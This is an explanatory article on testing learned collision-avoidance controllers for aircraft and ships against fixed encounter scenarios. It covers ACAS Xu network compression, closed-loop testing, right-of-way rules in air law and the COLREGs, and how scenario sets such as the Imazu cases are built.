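# Testing learned controllers for vehicles and aircraft against fixed encounter scenarios and expected maneuvers

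## Learned controllers, encounters and how a test runs

Encounter testing checks the software that steers an aircraft, ship or car around other traffic. A tester sets up an encounter, a situation in which two craft will come dangerously close unless at least one acts. The software steers one craft, the ownship, and must avoid the other, the intruder. The tester then compares what the software did with the expected maneuver, which is the action that a rule, a reference model or an expert prescribes for that encounter. Engineers have simulated aircraft encounters since the 1980s. They now also use the method to test learned controllers, which are control policies, usually neural networks, produced by training rather than written as rules.

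Engineers build learned controllers in three main ways, which differ in what a tester can compare the controller against. In compression, engineers compute the best action for every situation in a very large table, then train a network to reproduce the table in far less memory. The tester can use the original table as an answer key. In reinforcement learning, which provides no answer key, the controller acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the outcome (a heavy penalty for a collision, a light one for a needless turn), and training shifts the controller toward actions that scored well. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that deep reinforcement learning spares designers from dividing the space of situations into a grid, but that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning. In imitation, which is common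 for cars, a network trains on recordings of human driving until its steering and braking come close to the driver's, so the human driver is the natural standard. However, ordinary driving includes few near-collisions, so the training data has the fewest examples of the encounters that matter most to a tester.

### From written rules to a table to a network

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good running example because its controllers have progressed from written rules to tables to experimental networks. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), used on large airliners since the 1990s, follows written rules. It projects both flight paths as straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it chooses a maneuver in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the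 pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest maneuver in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the options range from a limit on climbing to a descent at 2,500 feet per minute. The mildest sufficient option is a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, so TCAS advises the pilot to do that.

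The same review estimates that collision risk falls by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries TCAS, and about 62 when both carry it and follow its advisories. But as traffic grew denser, the TCAS rules produced more and more nuisance alerts, and any change to a rule or threshold could affect both collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were hard to predict.

Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of costs. Designers describe the encounter as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. They attach a large cost to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, which is the system's output to the pilot or autopilot. Dynamic programming then fills in the table, working backward from the moment of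 collision:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In flight, the system estimates the current state, looks up the cost of each advisory and issues the one with the lowest cost. Because sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over several likely states.

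The best action is sometimes to do nothing. In the review's simplified example, the optimal policy gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it. It also delays its advisory when two aircraft in level flight are at nearly the same altitude and the intruder may still end up above or below. A test that expected a maneuver in every dangerous encounter would therefore mark even the optimized table as failing.

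ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives vertical advisories. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, adds horizontal ones, and its horizontal logic describes an encounter by seven variables. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list them with the ranges that the prototype should handle:

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Range, ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
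| Bearing, θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose | −180° to 180° |
| Relative heading, ψ | Intruder's heading minus ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| Ownship speed | | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | What the system issued a second earlier | One of five |

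The five advisories are weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and clear of conflict. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

A table over seven variables is enormous. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a version that other engineers had thinned out by a factor of 180. It still had 120 million grid points with five scores each and took up over 2 gigabytes, while they judged that older avionics could hold about 120 megabytes. They trained a network to output the five scores for any state. Training with an ordinary squared-error penalty reproduced the scores well but often changed which advisory scored highest, because the best and second-best scores tend to be close. The network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time.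 They therefore penalized the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high, and agreement on turns rose to 90 to 94 percent. Across all grid points, the network's advisory differed from the table's about 2 percent of the time.

That single network took up 2.4 megabytes but ran fifty times slower than the table lookup. Splitting the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, removed the speed penalty because only one runs at a time. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units; the set that researchers now share as a benchmark has 50 units per layer. The final networks closely approximated the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, they had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The rate was 1.451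 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. The networks reversed the direction of an advisory somewhat more often, in 3.1 percent of encounters against 2.7.

These 45 networks are a research prototype, not the fielded system. The published ACAS Xu design uses lookup tables, and Julian and colleagues themselves called neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. A European Union rule (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either the current TCAS logic, version 7.1, or ACAS Xa, and exempts unmanned aircraft. The networks matter because many researchers have tested methods on them. A July 2026 contest still used them to compare verification tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

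Memory is still the usual argument for compression, but the difficulty lies with the horizontal tables, which are much larger than the vertical ones. Julian and his co-authors report that conventional compression was adequate for the vertical tables of ACAS Xa, which regulators have accepted. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2-gigabyte table with the 512 megabytes in a recent flight management computer and concludes that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics, which is too broad a claim about the whole family.

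### Why reading the network does not help

A reviewer can read a rule in TCAS and work out when it applies and what follows. This ties each behavior to a line that someone can question and change, although reading alone was never enough because the rules interact. The ACAS X table contains no reasons for its entries, but a reviewer can look up the entry for each state on its grid.

A network can't be inspected line by line or entry by entry. Each small ACAS Xu network consists of about 11,000 numbers, and nearly all of them take part in computing every output. When Julian and colleagues deleted the weakest connections from their large network, a few at a time, the advisories changed sporadically all over the policy rather than in one identifiable kind of encounter. No particular weight handles head-on encounters, so nobody can inspect that case by finding its weights.

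Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many even for a program to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Reluplex* made the 45 networks a standard test case, call manual reasoning about large networks impossible because people cannot make sense of their structure. Testers must instead examine the network's behavior, either by feeding it situations and checking what comes out or by having a program prove something about its outputs. Katz and colleagues also point out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters, the scale of earlier certification work, cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

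### One pass through the test loop

In a head-on encounter at equal altitude, for example, the tester sets the initial state: a range of 20,000 feet, a bearing of zero, a relative heading of 180 degrees, both speeds at 500 feet per second, τ at zero, and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". If neither aircraft maneuvers, they meet in 20 seconds.

The test program picks the network that belongs to this τ and previous advisory, feeds it the other five numbers and reads off five scores. (In the benchmark networks the lowest score wins, whereas in the 2018 paper the highest does, and a test program that mixes up the two will run the worst advisory every time.) Suppose the result is strong right. The program now moves both aircraft forward by one second. In the simple model that Bak and Tran use, each aircraft has a position (x, y), a constant speed v and a heading φ, and

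dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = u

where u is the turn rate that the advisory sets for the ownship, and zero for the intruder, which flies straight. From the new positions the program recomputes the inputs. The range is now about 19,000 feet, the intruder lies 3 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and the headings differ by 177 degrees. The previous advisory is now strong right, so a different network runs next. The program records the states and the advisory, and the cycle repeats.

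If the advisory stays at strong right for twelve seconds and then changes to clear of conflict, the aircraft pass each other about 4,300 feet apart. The tester can now judge both the separation and the maneuver. The separation never comes near 500 feet, so there is no NMAC. The maneuver is a right turn, which the right-of-way rules for aircraft require of both pilots when they meet head-on.

A controller can pass on separation but fail on the maneuver. Because this intruder flies straight, a strong left turn for the same twelve seconds would have given the same 4,300 feet by symmetry, but it would have failed the maneuver check. The direction matters because an intruder that obeyed the rules would turn to its own right, toward the side the ownship had just chosen.

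Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, an intruder that never turns, and an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They reason that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A failure in such a test is therefore hard to excuse, but a pass doesn't show how the controller handles slow pilots, noisy sensors or intruders that maneuver. Julian and his co-authors did include sensor noise in their simulations.

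### Single outputs and whole trajectories

The loop above is a closed-loop check. The controller's output moves the craft, the movement changes the next input, and the tester judges the whole trajectory. An open-loop check stops after one output. For example, one property that Katz and colleagues tested in *Reluplex* is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the ownship. A tester can check this on one input by running the network once, without a model of how aircraft fly.

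Open-loop checks take little computation and identify the faulty output directly. They cannot establish that the aircraft stay apart, since a correct first turn may be followed by a reversal three seconds later, or may come too late for the aircraft's turning circle. The prototype networks also have a strong bias toward repeating the last advisory, so they may command a turn for a distant intruder merely because the previous output was a turn. *Reluplex* describes this behavior as acceptable. In an open-loop check, the tester has to choose the previous advisory and may pick one that would never occur in flight with the other inputs, whereas in a closed-loop run it follows from the controller's earlier outputs. Bak and Tran argue that most verification work on these networks has been limited to open-loop properties, although collision avoidance is a closed-loop problem. Their own closed-loop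 analysis found collisions.

### Scenarios, design domain and operational profile

The head-on test above is a concrete scenario, meaning that every parameter has a fixed value, so a program can run it. A logical scenario gives ranges instead, for example a head-on encounter with a starting range between 10,000 and 30,000 feet and speeds between 300 and 700 feet per second. One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), which is about automated-car testing, also describes two less specific levels. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language ("a car cuts in"), and an abstract scenario puts that description in machine-readable form.

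The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to work. For a car, it might cover road types, weather and speeds. For the ACAS Xu prototype, the ranges in the table of variables serve as a minimal ODD. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second is inside it, and one flying at 1,300 is outside.

An ODD marks a boundary but does not specify how often anything inside it happens. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that the system will meet in use. Two aircraft can share an ODD and have very different profiles if one crosses empty ocean and the other circles a busy airport. Aviation has unusually good data for estimating these profiles. According to Katz and colleagues, the encounter models updated before the development of ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United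 States. One part of such a model gives the probability of each starting state, and another gives the probability of each change from one time step to the next, so a simulator can sample each kind of encounter about as often as it occurs in that airspace. A fixed list of scenarios usually has no such probabilities, so a head-on pass counts as one test whether aircraft meet that way every day or once in ten years.

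## Head-on, overtaking and crossing: what the rules require

In traffic encounters, the expected maneuver usually comes from law. Aircraft in the United States follow section 91.113 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.113), and eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* has the current wording. The international rules are in *Annex 2* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. These rules apply without exception over the high seas, and Britain repeats them almost word for word in UK CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*. Ships follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which NOAA, the US ocean agency, prints beside the American inland rules.

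All three texts use the same three encounter types, and their answers nearly agree:

| | 14 CFR 91.113 | Annex 2 | COLREGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both turn right | Both turn right | Both turn right and pass left side to left side (Rule 14) |
| Overtaking | The overtaker turns right and passes well clear | The overtaker turns right and keeps clear | The overtaker keeps clear, on either side (Rule 13) |
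| Crossing | The craft with the other on its right gives way | Same | Same, and it avoids crossing ahead if it can (Rule 15) |
| Craft with right of way | No stated duty to hold course | Holds heading and speed | Holds course and speed (Rule 17) |

The small differences matter to a tester because overtaking on the left breaks both air rules but no rule at sea. Researchers sometimes confuse the air and sea rules. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) states that the COLREGs require its robotic boat to overtake on the right, but Rule 13 names no side. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) gets the rule right, and its ship planner favors passing on the left.

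The table also applies only to two craft of the same kind that can see each other. A powered aircraft gives way to a glider on either side, and a motor ship gives way to a sailing vessel or one engaged in fishing. Rules 11 to 18 apply only to ships in sight of one another. In fog, when a ship detects another by radar alone and a risk of collision exists, Rule 19 requires it to act in ample time, whichever side the other ship is on. A controller is therefore right to hold course for a ship crossing from its left in clear weather but not in fog, so a ship scenario has to specify the visibility as well as the geometry.

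### The stand-on duty and its exceptions

In overtaking and crossing encounters, the give-way craft must keep clear, and the stand-on craft must hold its course and speed, which lets the give-way craft plan around it.

At sea, Rule 17 requires the stand-on ship to hold course and speed at first. It *may* maneuver as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action. It *must* maneuver once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. If it maneuvers under the earlier permission in a crossing, it should, if circumstances allow, avoid turning left for a ship on its left. The give-way ship must keep out of the way throughout.

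The expected maneuver for a stand-on ship therefore depends on what the intruder does and on when in the encounter the tester checks. In one case from the planner study above, a ship approaching from the left must give way but keeps going. The ownship then has to avoid the collision, preferably without turning left. Many studies leave out the stand-on rules. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) trains a controller for a 320-meter tanker, assumes that other ships sail in straight lines, and concentrates on encounters in which the tanker must give way. Good results in those encounters are little evidence that the controller would hold course when it should, or stop holding it in time.

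The air rules have a general exception instead of stages. No rule in Annex 2 relieves a pilot of responsibility for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, expressly including maneuvers that a collision avoidance system advises. The US rule, 91.113, does not require the aircraft with right of way to hold its heading. A test that fails the ownship for turning while it has right of way therefore enforces Annex 2 but goes beyond 91.113.

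### Sorting an encounter by its angles

A test program has to turn these words into numbers. It uses the same bearing θ and relative heading ψ as ACAS Xu, but here measures both clockwise from 0 to 360 degrees. From these it computes the bearing of the ownship as seen from the intruder:

β = θ + 180° − ψ

The program first checks whether there is any danger of collision. Let p be the intruder's position relative to the ownship and w its relative velocity. If neither craft maneuvers, they come closest after a time t\* = −(p · w) / |w|², at a distance of |p + t\*w|. If that distance is large, or the time is negative because the craft are already separating, the right-of-way rules don't apply.

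Otherwise, the program can sort a ship encounter in this order:

1. If β lies between 112.5 and 247.5 degrees, the ownship is coming up from behind. It is overtaking and keeps clear.
2. If θ lies in that range, the intruder is overtaking and the ownship stands on.
3. If the intruder is nearly dead ahead and the headings are nearly opposite, the encounter is head-on and both turn right.
4. Anything left is a crossing. The ownship gives way if the intruder is on its right and stands on if it is on its left.

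Overtaking comes first because Rule 13 overrides the other steering rules. With "nearly" set at 5 degrees, as in the tanker study, one case of each type works out as follows:

| | Range | Speeds (ownship, intruder) | θ | ψ | β | Closest approach if neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 4 nautical miles | 12 and 12 knots | 2° | 183° | 359° | 65 m after 10 min |
| Overtaking | 2 nautical miles | 15 and 10 knots | 10° | 355° | 195° | 12 m after 23 min |
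| Crossing | 3 nautical miles | 12 and 12 knots | 45° | 270° | 315° | 0 m after 11 min |

In the first case, both bearings are within 5 degrees of dead ahead and the headings are within 5 degrees of opposite, so both ships turn right. In the second, the intruder is slightly to the right of the bow, where a crossing ship might also be, but β puts the ownship 15 degrees off the intruder's stern, so the ownship is overtaking. In the third, the intruder comes from the right, so the ownship gives way and should pass behind. In the mirrored crossing case, with θ at 315 and ψ at 90 degrees, the ownship stands on.

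The program should classify each encounter once and keep the result. Both the COLREGs and Annex 2 require an overtaking craft to keep out of the way until it is past and clear, however the bearing changes. A program that reclassified the encounter every second would wrongly relabel it as a crossing as soon as an overtaker on the right drew level, and would give the overtaker the right of way halfway through the pass.

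### Sixty-nine degrees off the tail

The angle that separates overtaking from crossing differs between air and sea, and within a narrow band the difference reverses which craft must give way. Suppose one craft travels north at 10 units of speed and a second, moving at 12, approaches from behind and to the right, 69 degrees off the first craft's tail. The two are on a collision course if the second heads about 18 degrees left of north.

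Annex 2 defines an overtaking aircraft as one approaching from the rear at less than 70 degrees to the other's plane of symmetry. COLREG Rule 13 sets the limit for ships at 22.5 degrees abaft the beam, which is 112.5 degrees from the bow or 67.5 from the stern. The rules therefore differ for an approach at 69 degrees from the rear on the other's right side. An aircraft on that approach is overtaking and must give way, whereas a ship is crossing and stands on while the ship in front gives way.

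Both definitions refer to the lights that craft show at night. A craft is overtaking if it can see neither of the other's colored sidelights. The 2.5-degree gap reverses the duties only when a craft approaches from the right rear. A craft approaching from the left rear on a collision course has the other craft on its right, so it gives way whether the encounter counts as overtaking or crossing.

Under Rule 13(c) of the COLREGs, a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. A watch officer who estimates 69 degrees by eye could easily be wrong by two degrees, so the approaching ship should keep clear. This is safer because two ships that both give way are usually better off than two that both hold course. But a simulator supplies exact positions, so the rule doesn't apply to a computed bearing of 69.0 degrees unless the tester adds a margin. With a margin of two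 degrees, this case becomes overtaking at sea as well.

Neither air rule has such a clause, and 91.113 gives no overtaking angle. American testers who use 70 degrees take that figure from the international rule. CASA's *Rules of the air* shows that Australia follows the international rule too.

Published classifiers can fail on this case in another way. The tanker study sorts encounters by a table that sets ranges for both bearing and relative heading. For a crossing, the headings must differ by at least 67.5 degrees, and here they differ by 18. The case also falls outside the overtaking range, which starts at 67.5 degrees off the stern. The table therefore assigns it to no encounter type, even though the ships will collide if neither acts. A program that sorts by relative heading alone, as the robotic-boat study does for vessels ahead, would probably treat it as overtaking because the courses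 are nearly parallel.

### Terms without numbers

The 70 and 67.5 degree limits are exact, but most of the terms that decide a test have no numerical definition. According to the tanker study, the COLREGs lack measurable quantities for judging compliance because they were written in the 1970s for human seafarers.

The rules don't give an exact angle for a head-on encounter. The US rule covers aircraft meeting head-on "or nearly so", Annex 2 has "approximately so", and the COLREGs refer to "nearly reciprocal courses". *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) describes head-on ships as having opposite headings and crossing ships as having headings at right angles, but most real encounters fall somewhere between the two. The tanker study allows 5 degrees either way, and *Staying on Spec* (2026), which uses model ships in a laboratory pool, allows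 10.

This factor of two can change the expected maneuver. For example, suppose an ownship at 10 knots is on a collision course with an intruder at 20 knots. The intruder is 6 degrees to the left of the ownship's bow, and their headings differ by 171 degrees. Under the 10-degree limits, the encounter is head-on and the ownship must turn right. Under the 5-degree limits, it is a crossing from the left and the ownship must hold its course, so a controller that turns right would pass the first test but fail the second. Rule 14(c) supports the wider limits, since a ship in doubt must assume that the situation is head-on.

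The choice also affects which encounters a tester runs. *Staying on Spec* ran 120 trials, half set up as head-on and half as crossing, but small errors in the ships' starting directions moved some across the boundary. The final count was 52 head-on encounters and 68 crossings, which the study attributes to the narrow head-on sector. With a limit of 5 degrees, more trials would presumably have changed category.

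"Well clear" is harder still, because it depends on the craft and the circumstances. Neither air rule gives a distance. In the reinforcement learning study, the tanker's safety zone is made of four quarter-ellipses that extend three ship lengths (960 meters) in two directions and one length (320 meters) in the other two. A collision occurs whenever the middle of another ship enters the zone. This rule is workable in a simulator, but another team could reasonably choose a zone of a different size and get a different failure count from the same runs.

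An earlier learned ship controller shows the same gap. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the controller reliably turned right when the other ship approached within 5 degrees of head-on. In crossings, it passed behind the other ship up to an approach angle of about 45 degrees, and beyond that it crossed ahead with what the study calls a good margin. The study defends this on the grounds that "keep well clear" is vague. But Rule 15 separately requires the give-way ship to avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow, and in a simple two-ship simulation on open water they usually do. A tester who measured only distance would therefore pass runs that a strict tester would fail.

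The rules also don't specify how early a ship must act. Rule 16 requires "early and substantial action", and Rule 8 requires a change of course large enough for another ship to notice, without a succession of small alterations. This is a problem for learned controllers, because a reward for saving time or fuel favors small, late turns. Timing is also sensitive to settings that look minor. In simulations for *Staying on Spec*, doubling the time horizon for judging collision risk made the evasive turn start at 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish report on algorithms for autonomous ships, found that different parameter values led to different actions, and warned that such ships may be hard for others to predict. A tester can write these conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, but still has to choose the numbers.

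The right-of-way rules deal with craft in pairs, so a third craft can make them contradictory. If one ship crosses from the right and another from the left, the ownship must give way to the first and hold course for the second, a conflict that a table of two-ship encounters can't resolve.

Aircraft systems have a working method for handling more than one intruder, although it does not come from the right-of-way rules. Katz and colleagues explain in their aircraft review that ACAS X scores each possible advisory against each intruder separately, keeps the worst score for each advisory, and issues the advisory whose worst score is best. When two intruders are at equal distances on either side, turning left and turning right can score equally badly, and the system then selects no maneuver. A tester who applied the crossing rule to the intruder on the right would wrongly count this as a missed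 turn.

### When both aircraft turn

The same review also considers how two aircraft should maneuver when both carry an avoidance system. Vertical advisories are simple, with one aircraft climbing and the other descending, but horizontal turns depend on the type of encounter. Aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, because they face opposite ways and two right turns take them to opposite sides. In an overtaking encounter, they should turn in opposite directions, since two right turns from nearly the same heading would keep them together. The review finds the best choice less clear for crossing encounters.

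A simplified case shows the difficulty. Two aircraft fly at equal speed toward the same point on paths at right angles. Each is 10,000 feet from that point, and each can turn 45 degrees instantly. The outcomes are:

| Maneuver | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Both turn right, or both turn left | 10,000 ft |
| Each turns away from the other | About 14,100 ft, on parallel paths |
| Each turns toward the other | Collision |
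| The give-way aircraft turns right and the other holds course | About 5,400 ft |

If one aircraft turns left and the other right, they either get the largest separation or collide, depending on which one turns which way. Even the largest separation helps little, because the aircraft end up flying side by side and the conflict returns when they resume their original courses. Other speeds and crossing angles would change how the combinations of turns rank.

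ACAS Xu handles this with a second table, which engineers compute in much the same way as the table of advisories. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first, regardless of right of way. It then looks up the best message for the other aircraft and sends either "do not turn left" or "do not turn right". The other system adds a large penalty to any turn that the message forbids.

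The expected maneuver depends on which layer of protection is being tested. Collision avoidance systems are most active in the last minute before a possible collision, after air traffic controllers and pilots have had time to separate the aircraft. In an overtaking encounter, the right-of-way rule requires the rear aircraft to turn right and the front one to hold its heading, but the avoidance system's coordination logic may turn the front one left. Annex 2 allows that left turn because an aircraft with the right of way must still act to avert a collision. Scoring an avoidance system only against the right-of-way rule will therefore count permitted maneuvers as violations.

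### When the law changes the expected maneuver

Revising the rules can also change the expected maneuver for the same encounter geometry. The 1972 revision of the COLREGs left the rules for the three encounter types substantially the same, but its new Rule 17 let the stand-on ship act somewhat earlier than before (US Coast Guard, 1973). An early avoiding turn that broke the old rule could therefore comply with the new one.

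A larger change is pending for drones. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. A later notice, FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), summarizes the right-of-way provision. Drones would have presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions:

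- the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out, a radio system that regularly transmits an aircraft's location, or through an approved alternative;
- the encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- the encounter takes place over the most densely populated areas.

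Suppose a fixed-wing drone over farmland meets a light airplane coming from its right. Under the ordinary crossing rule, the drone gives way. Under the proposal, it would give way only if the airplane was broadcasting its position; otherwise, the airplane's pilot would have to yield. A scenario that records only positions, headings and speeds can't determine the expected maneuver here.

The proposal drew about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way. Critics objected that the rules would vary confusingly from one area to another and that crewed aircraft would have practical difficulty yielding to drones. Because a small drone is hard to see, a test in which the pilot always yields would miss the case that worries the critics most. Other commenters supported wider use of position broadcasting, and the FAA reopened comments on these questions for two weeks in January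 2026.

The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported the filing before the rule's contents were public. The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The pilots' association AOPA wants the FAA to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which are based on how well each aircraft can maneuver, and to require these drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, broadcasting or not. Until a final rule takes effect, 91.113 still determines the expected maneuver in US airspace. If the proposal survives review, testers will have to specify whether each crewed intruder is broadcasting.

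## How a fixed set of scenarios is built

Testers take encounters from lists written by experts, records of accidents and ordinary traffic, and statistical models of traffic. The possible cases always outnumber those anyone can run, so testers also have to choose which to include. Because the set is fixed, they can rerun the same cases after every software update and see which results have changed.

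### Expert lists and the Imazu problem

The best-known expert list for ships comes from H. Imazu's 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of Tokyo. Researchers call its first 22 cases the Imazu problem. The ownship meets one other ship in cases 1 to 4, two in cases 5 to 11, and three in cases 12 to 22. The first four cases are a head-on meeting, a crossing from the right, an overtaking and a crossing from the left. The rest combine these types at various angles. A further 20 cases are more complex, and researchers use them less often.

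To run a case, a tester needs positions, courses and speeds. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) gives values for a hydrofoil craft traveling at 25 knots among ships traveling at 10. With these numbers, case 12 contains all three encounter types at once:

| Intruder's starting position | Its course, relative to the ownship's | Encounter | Closest approach if nobody acts |
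|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nautical miles ahead | Opposite | Head-on | 0 m after 12.0 min |
| 3 miles ahead, 0.3 to the left | 10° to the right | Ownship overtakes | 80 m after 11.9 min |
| 3.44 miles ahead, 1.55 to the right | 45° to the left | Crossing from the right | 330 m after 11.7 min |

A right turn is consistent with every duty here. The head-on rule requires it, the turn takes the ownship behind the crossing ship, and the overtaking rule allows passing on either side. Case 16 is harder because two ships cross from the left and one from the right, so the stand-on and give-way duties conflict.

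No authority chose these cases as the common benchmark. They probably spread because a researcher can run all 22 and show them in one figure, and because identical cases allow comparison with earlier methods. Hasegawa (2013), in *From Ship Manoeuvrability, Controllability, Captain's Model, Traffic Model to Accident and Tsunami*, ran case 13 in a marine traffic simulator. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* used the Imazu cases as a validation set for a learned tanker controller. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, still use them in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*.

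In *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the benchmark. First, all the ships in a case are due to meet at the same place and time, as in the table above, which rarely happens at sea. Second, the starting states are fixed, although a small change in speed, course or position can completely alter what a controller does.

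A small change in a ship's course can also change the correct maneuver. In case 16, the ownship is 111.2 degrees off the bow of one of the ships coming from the left. That is just inside the 112.5-degree limit for a crossing, so the ownship should hold its course and speed. If the other ship's course pointed 1.5 degrees further left, the ownship would be overtaking it and would have to keep clear. This version also never tests whether the ownship holds its course while another ship overtakes it, because the other ships travel at 10 knots and the ownship at 25.

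Pedersen and his co-authors work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. They chose 55 situations with one, two or three other ships, based on historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. They intend the set for screening, and if the software fails any situation, its developers must fix it before testing continues.

### Collision reports and traffic records

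Ships in real collisions often broke the rules, but scenario lists written by experts usually assume that the other ships obey them. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) therefore starts from Korean accident reports for 2019 to 2023. It excludes fishing and pleasure craft, anchored or drifting ships, and anything slower than 4 knots, which leaves 19 collisions, 12 in open sea and 7 in port.

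They then recovered each ship's track from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships report their position, course and speed. They also found 11 bystanders whose movements might have influenced the colliding ships. Finally, they made each ship the ownship in one scenario. With two ships from each of 19 collisions and the 11 bystanders, this gave 49 scenarios.

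In one of these collisions, a 176-meter tanker and a 29-meter vessel met on a clear night with 2-meter waves. The same tracks provide two crossing tests, since the controller should stand on when the tanker is ownship and give way when the smaller vessel is. Seen from the larger ship, ten of the twelve open-sea collisions were crossings, one was head-on and one was an overtaking. A list with equal numbers of each encounter type would therefore underrepresent crossings.

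Accident cases have their own bias toward encounters that human crews got wrong. Pedersen and colleagues note that a situation that is hard for a navigator may be easy for software, and vice versa. If the other ship replays its recorded track, it can't react when the controller does something the original crew didn't do. Lee and his co-authors present their set as a supplement to tests of normal operation.

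Records of ordinary traffic are plentiful but contain few close encounters. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) filtered about 30 gigabytes of US coastal traffic data from January 2019 down to 49 scenarios. These required fewer avoidance maneuvers than the paper's other simulated traffic. AIS tracks also don't record the weather, which the Korean team could take from accident investigations.

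### Scripted flights and encounter models

Aircraft developers use fixed lists and statistical models for different purposes. During the development of ACAS Xa for airliners, test pilots flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. A script prescribes how the two aircraft approach each other, so engineers know in advance what the system should detect.

Cost limits the number of developmental flights. As Katz and colleagues explain, these flights include only encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely separated throughout, so they exclude the most dangerous cases. The flights were used to check the simulators against reality, collect pilots' views on the alerts and find performance problems, but they were not meant to demonstrate that the system met its safety requirements. Airline pilots later flew with ACAS Xa for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic, which led to further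 adjustments to the alerts and the tracking software.

For the dangerous cases, engineers rely on simulation and draw the encounters from encounter models based on radar tracks. To build one, they search the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close, extract variables such as altitude and speed, and fit a probability distribution to all the variables together. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which:

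P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing to it. For example, altitude may be a parent of speed, because aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster.

Ignoring a link between variables such as altitude and speed distorts the test set. Suppose 70 percent of aircraft fly low, and 10 percent of the low aircraft and 80 percent of the high ones are fast. Then 31 percent of all aircraft are fast, and 7 percent are both low and fast. A simulator that drew altitude and speed independently would make 21.7 percent of its aircraft low and fast, about three times the correct share.

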